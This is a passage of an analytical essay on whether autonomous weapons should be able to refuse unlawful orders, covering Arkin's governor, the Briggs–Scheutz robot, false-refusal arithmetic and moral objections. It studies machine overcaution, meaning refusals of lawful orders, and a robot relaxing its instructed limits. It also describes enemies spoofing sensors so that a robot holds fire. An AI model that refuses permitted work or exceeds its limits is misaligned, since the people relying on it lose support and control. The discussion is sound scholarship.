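The governor starts from a proposed attack. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, start from a spoken instruction, and their robot accepts it only if five conditions hold:

- It knows how to do the task.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- The speaker's role obliges it to comply.
- The action breaks no principle it has to follow.

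The robot's explanation depends on which condition fails. This would be useful to an officer, who would need to respond differently to a robot that can't see the target than to one that has found children in the house.

The last two conditions meet in a single rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. The obligation depends on who gives the instruction. A supervisor can give ordinary instructions, but only an administrator can give certain others. A safety principle permits the robot to leave a goal undone if pursuing it might harm somebody, including the robot itself.

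Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a raised surface. A person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected nothing ahead to support it, so it refused and gave that reason. When the person repeated the instruction, the robot refused again because the action was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot agreed and walked. In other demonstrations, it refused to walk into an obstacle and refused an order from a speaker who lacked the necessary role. Briggs and Scheutz presented these as proofs of concept and planned more systematic tests.

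The robot gave way because its safety rule allowed exceptions and it accepted the person's word that one applied. In the house case, the officer might tell the robot that the children have left. If the robot accepts this, she can override its refusal with one sentence and no second signature. If it doesn't, it will sometimes refuse when she is right. An armed robot would also need a different safety rule, because almost any attack might harm somebody.

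In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016), Scheutz illustrates the problem of deception with a child who pretends to play catch with a robot, then ducks so that the ball flies out of an open window. To avoid the trick, the robot has to reason about the child's intentions as well as the throw, and Scheutz wrote that his programs were still a long way from handling such cases. When an interviewer asked about illegal military orders in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs pointed to Arkin's earlier work. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) added that the phrasing of a refusal also matters, a claim that has to be tested in experiments with people.

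A military machine would probably need to check both the speaker and the attack, as Grimal and Pollard's design does.

### How many refusals would be right

A machine that refuses most unlawful orders can still be wrong most of the time when it refuses. In an invented example, a force gives its machine 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. The machine refuses 9 of those 10, but it also refuses 5% of the 990 lawful orders, or about 50. Only 9 of its roughly 59 refusals, or about 15%, are correct.

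If the machine wrongly refuses only 0.5% of lawful orders, it makes about 5 false refusals instead of 50. Nearly two-thirds of its refusals are then correct, although it catches no more unlawful orders than before. Catching more unlawful orders would help far less. If the machine caught all ten but still refused 5% of lawful orders, about 17% of its refusals would be correct.

The result also depends on how rare unlawful orders are.

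| Unlawful orders per 1,000 | Lawful orders wrongly refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | About 15% |
| 10 | 0.5% | Just under 65% |
| 1 | 5% | Under 2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | About 15% |

All four rows assume that the machine catches 90% of unlawful orders. If *b* is the share of orders that are unlawful, *s* is the share of unlawful orders the machine catches, and *f* is the share of lawful orders it wrongly refuses, the share of its refusals that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Researchers have measured false refusals in language models, but Arkin's demonstrations give no value for *s* or *f*. An army with disciplined officers would hope that *b* is very small.

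These figures make the two-person override harder to rely on. In the first example, more than five out of six refusals are mistakes. Officers would learn this quickly, and many would start signing overrides out of habit, including for the nine orders the machine was right to refuse. Without an override, about 50 lawful orders would not be carried out, perhaps including some to protect soldiers under fire.

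A low share of correct refusals does not by itself make the machine useless. If each refusal delays an attack by ten seconds while an officer rechecks the picture, fifty unnecessary checks may be acceptable for the sake of stopping nine crimes. If a refusal leaves a patrol without covering fire, they may not be. Designers also need better information to lower both error rates at once. If they only raise the certainty that the governor requires before it fires, it will stop more attacks on civilians but also block more attacks on real combatants who show up poorly on the sensors.

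### What followed

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use his work. He said researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback".

The US military's main agency for advanced research, DARPA, returned to the subject fifteen years later with a programme called ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. It called for proposals in January 2024, and in December DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. One contractor, Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million, thirteen times Arkin's Army grant.

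DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to produce benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a given machine is to perform it. According to its web page, the programme does not develop autonomous systems or algorithms for them, so it is not building machines that refuse. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible."

The programme tests adherence to the commander's intent as well as to ethical norms. DARPA's descriptions don't explain how to score a machine when the commander intends something unlawful, the case that matters most for refusal. They also report no results. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* gives the programme's length as 24 months, so contracts from December 2024 would run until about the end of 2026.

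Arkin returned to the problem with DARPA funding and two co-authors from Lockheed Martin. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, undated, 2024 or later) proposes a score called an Autonomous Readiness Level. A zero means the proposed use is illegal, a one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Letters can mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as helping a soldier decide whether to shoot an armed child when the law permits it.

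The score combines the difficulty of the task, the evidence about the machine's design and testing, and its behaviour in many simulated variations of a mission. Arkin and colleagues again use the example of the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. They describe the method but report no test results. Their approach moves the main decision from the battlefield to testing. Commanders would use the score to help decide whether to send the machine at all, whereas the governor would stop a particular attack.

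*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous weapon could run many simulated scenarios, work out for itself how much weight to give each ethical consideration, and then decide whether to fire. That would replace a table like Arkin's, which an operator can read before the mission, with weights the operator may never see. At West Point, cadets and a software company have instead developed a program that trains commanders to use autonomous weapons and gives their tactical decisions an ethical score, according to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

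### The objection from perception

Critics object that the governor takes the hardest part of the job for granted. To apply a rule against shooting civilians, a machine has to recognise a civilian and often judge what a person is about to do. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, argues that combat is too fluid for any formal system to capture everything that matters morally. He quotes Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who concluded that such a system would need a complete description of both the relevant rules and the situation. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch raises the same objection to current systems, which it expects to struggle to tell civilians from combatants and to miss subtle signs of what people intend.

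The loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which Grimal and Pollard thought a checking system might have prevented, shows that a good rule can fail when the information is wrong. Fleischman points out that one cause was the software handling the shared radar data. It gave the airliner a label recently used for a fighter jet that was coming in to land, so the crew could mistake the flight for an aircraft descending to attack. A governor that received the same data would have started from the same mistake.

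Fleischman also cites a mathematical argument by Englert and colleagues, who construct an artificial situation in which one of a robot's two options is clearly better but no algorithm can determine which. This proves that no program can make every moral choice correctly. The proof is less of a problem for a governor that holds fire whenever it can't establish that an attack is permissible. Such a machine doesn't have to solve every case, though it will refuse some permissible attacks as a result.

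Arkin had answered some of these points before Fleischman wrote. The governor is meant to give the robot a way to act on information about targets once sensors can provide it, and the certainty threshold keeps the robot from firing on a guess. Arkin and colleagues describe their coded rules as a proof of concept that does not capture everything a battlefield requires. They add that a robot has no claim to self-defence and should put civilian lives before its own survival, so it can wait when a frightened soldier would shoot. Arkin also argued, in a passage Fleischman quotes, that the robot only needs to apply moral principles people have already agreed on, rather than work them out itself.

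The reply about waiting is the strongest, at least when only the robot is in danger. It is weaker when the robot is covering a squad, because the soldiers bear the risk while it waits. The reply about agreed principles understates how much judgement it takes to apply them, as the coded rule about museums shows.

Arkin and colleagues also kept machine learning out of the governor so that people could inspect its rules. The sensors can still use machine learning. If a learned program labels a farmer as a fighter with high certainty, the governor will apply its readable rules to the wrong person.

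A recent test gives the critics some support. *REBAR* (2026) tested an autonomous agent on a benchmark of 215 simulated configurations with 12 levels of ethical difficulty. The agent classified objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it scored low on refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in configurations with low ethical difficulty, and the paper advises against deploying it where such bystanders are likely. A test of one agent in one simulator can't show that the problem is insoluble, but it does show that a machine may recognise the objects around it and still fail at the task that lawful refusal depends on.

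### Does the governor make the weapons respectable?

Fleischman's second objection would stand even if the sensors worked. Weapons that seem ethical and spare a country's own soldiers make it easier to start a war, he argues, so a governor could reduce unlawful killing within each war while increasing the number of wars. He calls the research an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimises autonomous weapons and urges engineers to refuse to take part in it.

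Arkin argues in his defence that the weapons are coming anyway and that human soldiers have a dismal record. Fleischman denies that the weapons are inevitable and thinks the claim serves to discourage a ban. He also asks why Arkin, if he is so troubled by atrocities, did not focus on the leaders who began the war in Iraq.

Fleischman shows that the idea of a governor has influenced the debate over a ban. He quotes the philosopher John Sullins, who wrote in 2013 that if a system like Arkin's were developed, it would be immoral not to deploy robots equipped with it. When Sullins wrote this, the governor had run only in simulation. There is less evidence that the research led anyone to build or buy a weapon, and Arkin says the Defense Department showed little interest in his work.

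Benchmarks could shield a weapon from criticism better than the governor did, because a good score is easy to quote and few people will ask what the simulation left out. Benchmarks can also provide evidence against a weapon, as when *REBAR* advised keeping its agent away from civilians.

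## Moral arguments for and against machine refusal

Even if engineers built a machine that could recognise an unlawful attack as reliably as a good officer can, people would still disagree about whether it should be able to refuse to carry one out. They would disagree about whether soldiers or machines are more likely to resist a criminal order, who should make the final decision, and who is responsible for the people who die when a machine holds its fire.

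### Machines have no fear, anger or career

The argument from emotion has two premises:

1. Soldiers carry out some unlawful orders because they are frightened, angry, exhausted or worried about their careers.
2. A machine has no such feelings or worries.

Proponents of machine refusal conclude that a machine would refuse some unlawful orders that soldiers obey. More broadly, Lin and colleagues expect robots to be immune to fatigue and low morale, and to lack the adrenaline and stress that lead soldiers to overreact or avenge dead comrades.

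Many of those crimes don't begin with an order. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* describes Steven Green, an American private who sneaked away from a checkpoint in Iraq with three other soldiers. They raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. A robot at that checkpoint would not have shared their hatred, but its ability to refuse orders would have been irrelevant because nobody had ordered the crimes.

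When there is an order, the point about careers matters most, but a machine without a career will not necessarily refuse. If it has no rule against shooting prisoners, it will shoot them when ordered to. Its lack of emotion helps only once designers have installed such a rule, because then nobody can intimidate it into breaking the rule.

The usual reply is that feelings also restrain soldiers. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) retells George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like killing someone so "visibly a fellow-creature". The paper also quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who feared that weapons calibrated to use all the force the law allows would take lives that a hesitant human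 would have spared.

The legal scholar Heller (2023) thinks such critics imagine an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. He argues that anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spared out of compassion must also count the civilians they killed on purpose.

This exchange bears more on whether an army should use armed robots than on whether those robots should refuse orders. Robots lack compassion whether or not they can refuse, so that lack is no reason to prefer obedient ones. Designers might also program robots to spare people whom the law would let them kill, such as Orwell's soldier. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their case against autonomous weapons, but they see few signs that any state plans to do it.

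### Machines may know more than the commander

An attack can be unlawful because of facts the commander doesn't know, and a machine's sensors may detect those facts. Supporters of refusal conclude that a machine with this information should not attack. The standard example is an order to attack a house where the machine detects children. Lin and colleagues think robots' advantage will grow as fighting speeds up, because robots process information faster than people do.

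As in the house example, the machine's knowledge supports refusal only if a warning would not be enough. The commander may also know things the machine doesn't. For example, she may have heard by radio that the family left an hour ago and that the warm shapes behind the wall are goats.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI systems can produce false or misleading information that is often hard to detect, and that people tend to defer to these systems. An officer who defers to a robot may accept its mistaken refusal as readily as its mistaken choice of target.

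In another article, Schieman argues that following laws is much harder than it looks. Rules come in different kinds, the meaning of their words shifts, and applying them can require reasoning from almost anything a person knows. Better sensors won't settle whether a man carrying a rifle near a village is a fighter, a policeman or a shepherd, because telling which may depend on local custom or on what happened there last week.

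The argument from knowledge is therefore strongest for plain facts, such as the number of people in a room, and weakest for judgements, such as whether the expected harm is excessive. A designer who accepted this argument might let the machine refuse when friendly troops are in the blast area, but allow it only to warn when it calculates that too many civilians would die.

### Atrocities ordered from above

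A third argument for refusal concerns governments:

1. A ruler who wants a massacre needs many people to carry it out.
2. Some of them may refuse, and the ruler's fear of this limits what he orders.
3. Machines that always obey would remove that limit.
4. An army that uses armed machines should therefore make them able to refuse.

Opponents of autonomous weapons use the first three steps to reach a different conclusion. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned that dictators could use emotionless robots to crush their own people without fearing that the troops would turn on them, and it called for a ban. In Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), secretary general Agnès Callamard lists refusing an illegal order among the things autonomous weapons cannot do. Amnesty also argued in a statement to the UN Human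 Rights Council that robots, unlike trained police and soldiers, cannot by themselves tell legal orders from illegal ones.

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), Arthur Holland Michel points out that Amnesty's objection implies these weapons would be less of a problem if they could refuse unlawful orders. That is a fair point, but Amnesty also objects that the weapons lack empathy and compassion, which the ability to refuse would not give them.

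A ruler who relies on human soldiers needs thousands of them to obey, which is a check on the ruler's power. Robots that can refuse orders would do little to restore that check if the government controls their software. The government could order a version without the rules, or keep the rules and change the list of people who count as combatants. In Arkin's design, two people can authorise a change to the stored laws of war, so a ruler would need only those two officials and some programmers to cooperate.

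Those people could refuse too, and so could the company that supplies the software. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. The government blacklisted the company and struck a replacement deal with its competitor OpenAI the same day, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. The executive who oversaw OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days.

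This was a contract dispute, and no machine refused anything. But it suggests a powerful government can quickly find another supplier when one says no, at least if competitors are willing. Removing the old software takes longer, and the Pentagon had six months to do it.

Refusal would help more against a lower-ranking officer than against a government. A captain who wants to burn a village can't rewrite the robot's rules, and probably has nobody with him who can. A government could have them rewritten, so refusal would at most delay it and perhaps leave a record of who changed the code.

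Machine refusal could even strengthen a bad government, because whoever writes the refusal rules gains control over officers in the field. The mechanism that stops a robot from firing on a hospital could also stop it from firing on soldiers storming a parliament. Human troops given such a rule can at least ignore it.

### Who should have the last word

Critics of refusal argue that people bear the legal duties in war, and that whoever bears a duty should make the decisions that fall under it. A machine that blocks an order takes a decision away from the person responsible, so they conclude that machines should not be able to refuse orders.

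The first premise is sound. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, a study of the law of armed conflict, explains that the person using a machine must follow the law, while the machine has no such obligation and does not become a commander. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The phrase still has no agreed legal force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that countries remained sharply divided when a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in March.

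Most of these demands concern machines that kill. Human Rights Watch wanted its proposed ban to ensure that humans make "firing decisions". A robot whose only independent choice is to hold fire leaves the power to kill with people, although it limits which weapon they can use.

A refusal also carries out a human decision, since one person wrote the rule and another approved it. The conflict is between those people, who decided months ago, and the officer at the scene. Armies are used to such conflicts. For example, a general's standing order not to fire on mosques binds a lieutenant who wants to fire on one. But the lieutenant can call the general, or break the order in an emergency and explain herself afterwards. A robot without an override would leave her neither option. The critics' case against machine refusal is therefore strong if nobody can reverse the refusal, but weak if a second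 officer can.

They also assume that the commander is exercising judgement. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that software which proposes targets can reduce the person who approves them to a "nominal input". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that short decision times and trust in automation turn supervision into rubber-stamping. If that is right, a refusal would often test one program's target against another program's rules, and would take little judgement away from the officer. But the same hurried officer would also approve any override of the refusal, so that approval could be a rubber stamp too.

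### Blame for deaths after a refusal

Suppose the robot refuses to attack the house, and the insurgents leave that night and kill a patrol. The commander can say that she ordered the attack. The programmer can say that nobody could have foreseen this case, and punishing the robot would be pointless. If someone must be held responsible for the deaths, and none of the three can be, it seems wrong to let machines refuse orders.

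Human Rights Watch made the same argument about unlawful killings by autonomous weapons. Commanders would escape blame unless they had been reckless, and programmers would escape it unless they had caused the crime intentionally. Manufacturers are rarely punished for how armies use their products, and poor, displaced victims would find it very hard to sue them in a foreign court. A dead soldier's family might live in the same country as the manufacturer, which would make suing easier but wouldn't guarantee a win.

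Schieman rejects this reasoning in a reply to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Human Rights Watch cites. He regards the machine as a sophisticated tool and argues that soldiers and their commanders always share responsibility for what happens in war. His main example is Green, whom the army had enlisted despite a criminal record. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. The leaders who kept him on duty share some of the blame, because they had overwhelming evidence that he was unfit.

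By the same reasoning, a commander shares the blame for a patrol's deaths if she relied on a robot to cover the patrol when she knew that it often refused lawful orders. If careful testing had found no such problem, the deaths would be more like those caused by a well-maintained gun jamming. Blame is also easier to assign here than when a robot shoots a civilian, because the insurgents killed the patrol. The robot's builders failed to prevent the deaths, which is usually a lesser wrong than killing.

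People may also use the machine as an excuse. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that institutions' choices create any gap in accountability and that leaders may treat a machine's output as "moral insulation" from the violence they order. Refusal could give the same insulation to people who fail to act. An officer unwilling to risk her troops to defend a village could order the robot to do it, let it refuse, and blame it. An armed force could make this harder by requiring officers to record why they did not override a refusal.

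### What soldiers and enemies would learn

Two further objections predict how people would react to a machine that refuses.

One objection to machine refusal is that soldiers would see robots disobey without punishment and claim the same freedom, which would harm discipline in an army that depends on obedience. But soldiers already have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, so a robot that refused only those would set no new precedent.

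The objection is stronger if machines may refuse on wider grounds than soldiers. Under Grimal and Pollard's proposal, a machine would reject a lawful order if the officer gave it out of revenge. A private who had to carry out that order could reasonably ask why her judgement of the officer counted for less. Designers could avoid most of this problem by giving machines no wider grounds than soldiers have, except where a machine has information that the soldiers lack.

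The other objection is that an enemy could exploit refusal. A machine that follows fixed rules refuses predictably, so an enemy who learns the rules by watching or capturing one can create the conditions that make it hold fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists corrupted training data, deceptive sensor inputs and electronic warfare among the ways to turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability".

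Fighters who hide among civilians make attacks harder for any force that obeys the law, with or without robots, and the solution can't be to stop caring about the civilians. Faked signs of civilians are a more particular problem for robots. If a few heaters and a recording of children's voices make one robot refuse, they will probably work on every robot with the same software until somebody updates it. A platoon of soldiers is harder to fool all at once because its members notice different things.

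Keeping the rules secret would help against the enemy. But the soldiers who depend on the robot need to know when it will refuse, and the secret becomes harder to keep as more of them learn it. An override limits the damage if the officer recognises the trick in time.

### When a machine prevents a crime, has anyone obeyed the law?

Holland Michel's objection would stand even if the machine never made a mistake. He defines agentic refusal as a computer system's rejecting an instruction, or departing from it, to stay in line with a higher goal. A familiar example is a chatbot that declines to explain how to make mustard gas. He then argues, in effect:

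1. A person complies with the law when she means to follow it and acts on that intention.
2. When a machine blocks her unlawful order, the machine's rules produce the lawful result and her intention does not.
3. She has therefore not complied with the law, though she has not broken it either. Her position is "some third thing".
4. Lawful use of autonomous weapons requires people who can deliberately follow the law, so a machine that takes over this choice makes the requirement harder to meet.

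Holland Michel accepts that the results may be indistinguishable in practice from deliberate compliance. He thinks the problem grows as refusal mechanisms become more explicitly legal, because the machine then takes over more of the choice that the law leaves to the user. He wants people to examine this third thing, and at least name it, before they take it to war.

The idea has a background in legal theory. Lucy's *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* contrasts regulation by law with regulation by technology. For example, a driver can break a speed limit and pay the fine, but a car that can't exceed the limit gives her no choice about whether to obey it. Lucy thinks familiar legal systems are moving from law towards technology, and asks whether human agency can survive the change.

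Ordinary safeguards are a good test of Holland Michel's argument, because few people think a safety catch stops a soldier from being law-abiding. The catch prevents accidents, and the soldier can release it whenever he means to shoot. It works the same way whether or not the shot would be lawful, so Holland Michel can accept it without weakening his case.

The two-person rule is a harder case for his argument. Nuclear forces require two officers to act together before a launch, partly so that one officer cannot launch without authority. The rule takes a choice away from each officer for legal reasons, yet it would be odd to say that an officer who served under it for twenty years had neither followed the law nor broken it.

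Holland Michel could answer that the second officer decides to comply, whereas nobody present decides anything when a robot refuses. That difference is real, but it shows only that somebody has to exercise judgement, and the lawyers already did that when they approved the robot's rules.

Step 2 is also false in many cases. If an officer accidentally swaps two digits and enters a hospital's coordinates, a targeting computer that rejects them helps her attack lawfully, as she intended. The officer outside the house doesn't intend to kill children either, so a robot that stops her may bring about the result she would have chosen had she known about them.

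A commander who fears what she might order after losing friends could choose a robot that will refuse unlawful orders. Its refusal would then carry out her earlier, calmer intention. In Arkin's design, the operator reads and accepts any new prohibitions before the mission, so they are partly her own choice. A conscript who receives the robot without explanation has made no such choice.

Holland Michel's argument applies more directly to an officer who knows the order is criminal and insists on it. But Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers attempted crimes as well as completed ones, so a court could still judge her for ordering a robot to shoot prisoners even if it refused. She may be in much the same position as someone who pulls the trigger of a gun without noticing that a friend has unloaded it.

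The clearest example of someone who intends neither to obey the law nor to break it is an officer who has stopped thinking about the law because she relies on the machine to catch unlawful orders. She is dangerous because she will be no better prepared to apply the law herself when the robot breaks down or she uses a weapon that can't refuse. Holland Michel's conceptual argument can't settle whether refusing machines would produce many officers like her, which is a question for psychologists.

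He does give governments a reason to be careful about what they claim. Refusal software can be evidence that a state took precautions, but not that its officers exercise judgement. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, favours "mindful human control", which puts the human mind at the centre of any lethal decision. A warning suits that aim better than a silent block because it explains the problem and leaves the decision to the officer. If she then withdraws the order, she has complied with the law in the ordinary sense.

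None of this gives the people inside the house a reason to prefer an obedient robot.

### Is a power to stop force safer than a power to start it?

Shany and Shereshevsky also defend human choice, but they care most about the choice not to shoot. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never require it, so a soldier may spare an enemy out of pity or on a whim. Once an autonomous weapon replaces that soldier, neither the person who deployed it nor the person it targets can hope that it will do the same. A machine whose only discretion is to refuse orders does not take away this freedom, because it never makes anyone shoot.

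Machine refusal also avoids the most common moral objection to autonomous weapons. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) argues that the decision to end a life requires a conscience. A machine that refuses to fire does not make that decision. A mistaken refusal also seems easier to correct than a mistaken attack, since an army can attack later but cannot revive the dead. The case for a veto is therefore that attacks are usually optional, so a mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken attack.

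This holds for most planned attacks. An ammunition depot will usually still be there after a lawyer has reviewed the refusal. But it fails when someone's life depends on the shot. Suppose gunmen are walking towards a shelter where forty people are hiding. The robot expects its weapon to also kill two farm workers near the gunmen, which is over its limit for civilian deaths, so it refuses to fire. The gunmen then kill everyone in the shelter. The limit covers only deaths caused by the robot's own weapon, so the danger to the forty people doesn't affect its decision.

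Similarly, if a squad under fire calls for support and the robot refuses, the soldiers may be dead before anyone can review the decision. If a ship's gun refuses to shoot at an incoming missile, there may be no time to override it. In these cases refusal is as irreversible as an attack. The freedom not to attack is also narrower, because a commander owes protection to soldiers sent forward, and peacekeepers may have a mandate to protect civilians.

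A robot's refusal also does not stop the commander from using other weapons. If the commander turns to artillery, more civilians may die than if the robot had fired a small, accurate missile.

Error rates make a large difference to whether refusal does more good than harm. Let *r* be the share of refusals that are right, *B* the harm that a correct refusal prevents, and *C* the harm that a false refusal causes. Refusals do good on balance if:

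*rB* > (1 − *r*)*C*

In the invented example of 1,000 orders, the less accurate machine made about 50 false refusals and 9 correct ones. For its refusals to do more good than harm, a correct refusal would have to prevent over about five and a half times as much harm as a false one causes. The more accurate machine made about 5 false refusals and the same 9 correct ones, so a correct refusal would have to prevent only slightly more than half as much harm as a false one causes.

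The formula gives equal weight to a death the robot causes and a death it fails to prevent. People who think killing is worse than letting someone die would accept more false refusals. Soldiers who think they owe more to their comrades than to strangers might accept fewer.

The anti-stall mechanism in Grimal and Pollard's comparison lowers an aircraft's nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. Lowering the nose is the safe response to a stall, but it can be fatal if the aircraft isn't stalling. Whether holding fire is safe also depends on the situation.

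A designer could respond by letting the robot refuse during planned attacks but limiting it to warnings when friendly soldiers or civilians are under attack. However, a squad that sets out to raid a depot may be defending itself ten minutes later, and the robot would have to detect the change or be told about it. If it relies on being told, an officer could avoid a refusal by falsely reporting that she was under fire.

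## The argument that refusal and reporting would weaken a squad

When a robot holds its fire, the soldiers beside it carry much of the risk. But when Lin and colleagues described a threat to squad cohesion in 2008, they attributed it to the robot's video cameras and other sensors. Soldiers who know a robot is watching them may trust it less and become less willing to support each other.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge the reply that soldiers shouldn't give each other unlawful "support." Comradeship can be so strong that one team member helps cover up another's crime, and an army loses nothing of value if a camera discourages that. But Lin and colleagues don't think this fully resolves the problem, because a soldier may not know what orders a comrade has or why he wants help. If she is unsure, she may withhold justified and needed help out of caution.

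Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint shouts to his partner to fire on an approaching car, and she can't see what he has seen. With no camera behind her she would take his word for it, but with one she hesitates, because she may have to explain to an investigator why she shot at a car she knew nothing about. Her hesitation may kill them both if the car contains a bomb, but it may save the passengers if they are a family. Lin and colleagues count only the justified help that soldiers would withhold, but the same caution would also prevent some mistakes.

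Arkin's version of the objection is that human fighters may not accept robots monitoring them. This concerns the soldiers' attitude to the robot and leaves out their trust in each other. Arkin also lists monitoring among the advantages of robots, saying they could monitor the conduct of "all parties" on the battlefield, which would include the enemy. In the survey of US troops in Iraq that he cites, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Soldiers might reject a robot because it would report what comrades keep quiet about, which is the reason Arkin wants one.

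A critic needs two more premises to conclude from these worries that a refusing robot would weaken a squad. A refusal must change how soldiers regard the machine, their leader or each other, and that change must make them fight worse or take fewer risks for one another. This could happen in at least four ways: the squad can't count on the robot's support, soldiers treat it as an informer, its refusal undercuts their leader in public, or it seems loyal to somebody else.

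### Support under fire

A robot that refuses to fire can leave a squad exposed, but only if the squad depends on the robot, does not expect the refusal, and has no other way to do the job in time.

The usual reply is that soldiers can learn the robot's limits in advance. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) explains that people can control a machine before a moral problem arises or during one. Early control gives them more time to think, but they know less about the situation. If an officer decides before a patrol that the robot will not fire explosives into occupied buildings, the squad can plan around that limit, as it would around a mortar that can't hit anything close by. People also get better at predicting a system's responses as they work with it.

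This kind of refusal would also fit the rule that van Diggelen and colleagues propose for such teams, which is that humans make every moral decision but a machine may carry out a decision humans made earlier. They admit that the boundary is unclear when a machine has some freedom to interpret its instructions. A robot that applied a plain limit on occupied buildings would have little such freedom, whereas a robot that judged for itself whether the expected harm was excessive would have a lot and would be much harder for its squad to predict.

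Even when the limit is plain, soldiers may not know when it applies. They may know that the robot won't fire into an occupied building without knowing that it has just detected someone inside. A designer could partly solve this by having the robot show its status continuously, so that the squad leader can see that it would not fire at a particular building before she sends anyone across the street in front of it.

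A fictional example in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) shows another difficulty. The paper applies to robots the principle of mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to do it. In the example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital during a battle, with orders to send the commander a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the only workable detour adds 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

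Hepworth and colleagues think a good human subordinate would have done the same, and they are probably right. But if a machine may relax its limits to serve the wider purpose, a squad can't fully predict its behavior from those limits. If the vehicle had kept strictly to its limit, it would have been more predictable, but the casualty might have died beside the fallen tree.

Knowing about a risk is also different from agreeing to it. A private who learns that the robot may withhold its fire can prepare for that, but she still has to go on the patrol. Lin and colleagues mention a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in the South African army in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. They ask whether armies should warn soldiers about unusual risks from such machines, and whether consent matters when soldiers generally can't turn down a job.

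This harm probably has little to do with cohesion. A squad whose machine gun keeps jamming will lose confidence in the gun, and perhaps in the officers who issued it, but its members have no reason to trust each other less. They may still die because the gun jams, and a similar danger is a good reason not to make a squad depend on a robot that often refuses lawful orders by mistake, regardless of the effect on cohesion.

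### The robot as informer

The harm that Lin and colleagues describe occurs only if soldiers believe that the robot records them and that somebody may use the recording against them, and if this belief changes how they treat each other. None of this requires the robot to refuse orders, so an obedient robot with a camera could do the same harm.

Supporters of reporting reply that nobody is entitled to help with a crime and that a visible witness would prevent some crimes. Lin and colleagues expect the mere presence of "unblinking observers" to discourage atrocities, and Arkin thinks it might. But deterrence works only if soldiers behave differently when a robot watches them, which the cohesion objection also assumes. Supporters therefore can't dismiss the objection by saying that soldiers would soon forget about the camera. They have to show that being watched would discourage crimes much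 more than it discouraged lawful help.

How selective the effect is may depend on what the robot reports and who reads it. Lin and colleagues give the example of robots that report a soldier's "every action". Soldiers would have good reason to hate that, since it would include dozing on guard and complaining about the lieutenant. A robot that kept recordings only of the minutes around each use of force would give them less to fear, and a recording could clear a soldier of a false accusation. Such a robot would still make the woman at the checkpoint hesitate unless she trusted investigators to judge her by what she could have known at the time. Helmet cameras, which already record soldiers and police officers, offer some evidence about the effects of being recorded.

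A squad that resents a robot for reporting on it can also get rid of the robot. Arkin considers it an advantage that a commander can sacrifice a robot without reservation. A leader who wanted to hide misconduct could send the robot around the most dangerous corner first, and nobody would find the order suspicious.

### Contradicting the leader

A refusal could also weaken a leader's authority, but only if her soldiers heard about it, took it as a judgement on her, and let their doubts affect how they responded to her later orders.

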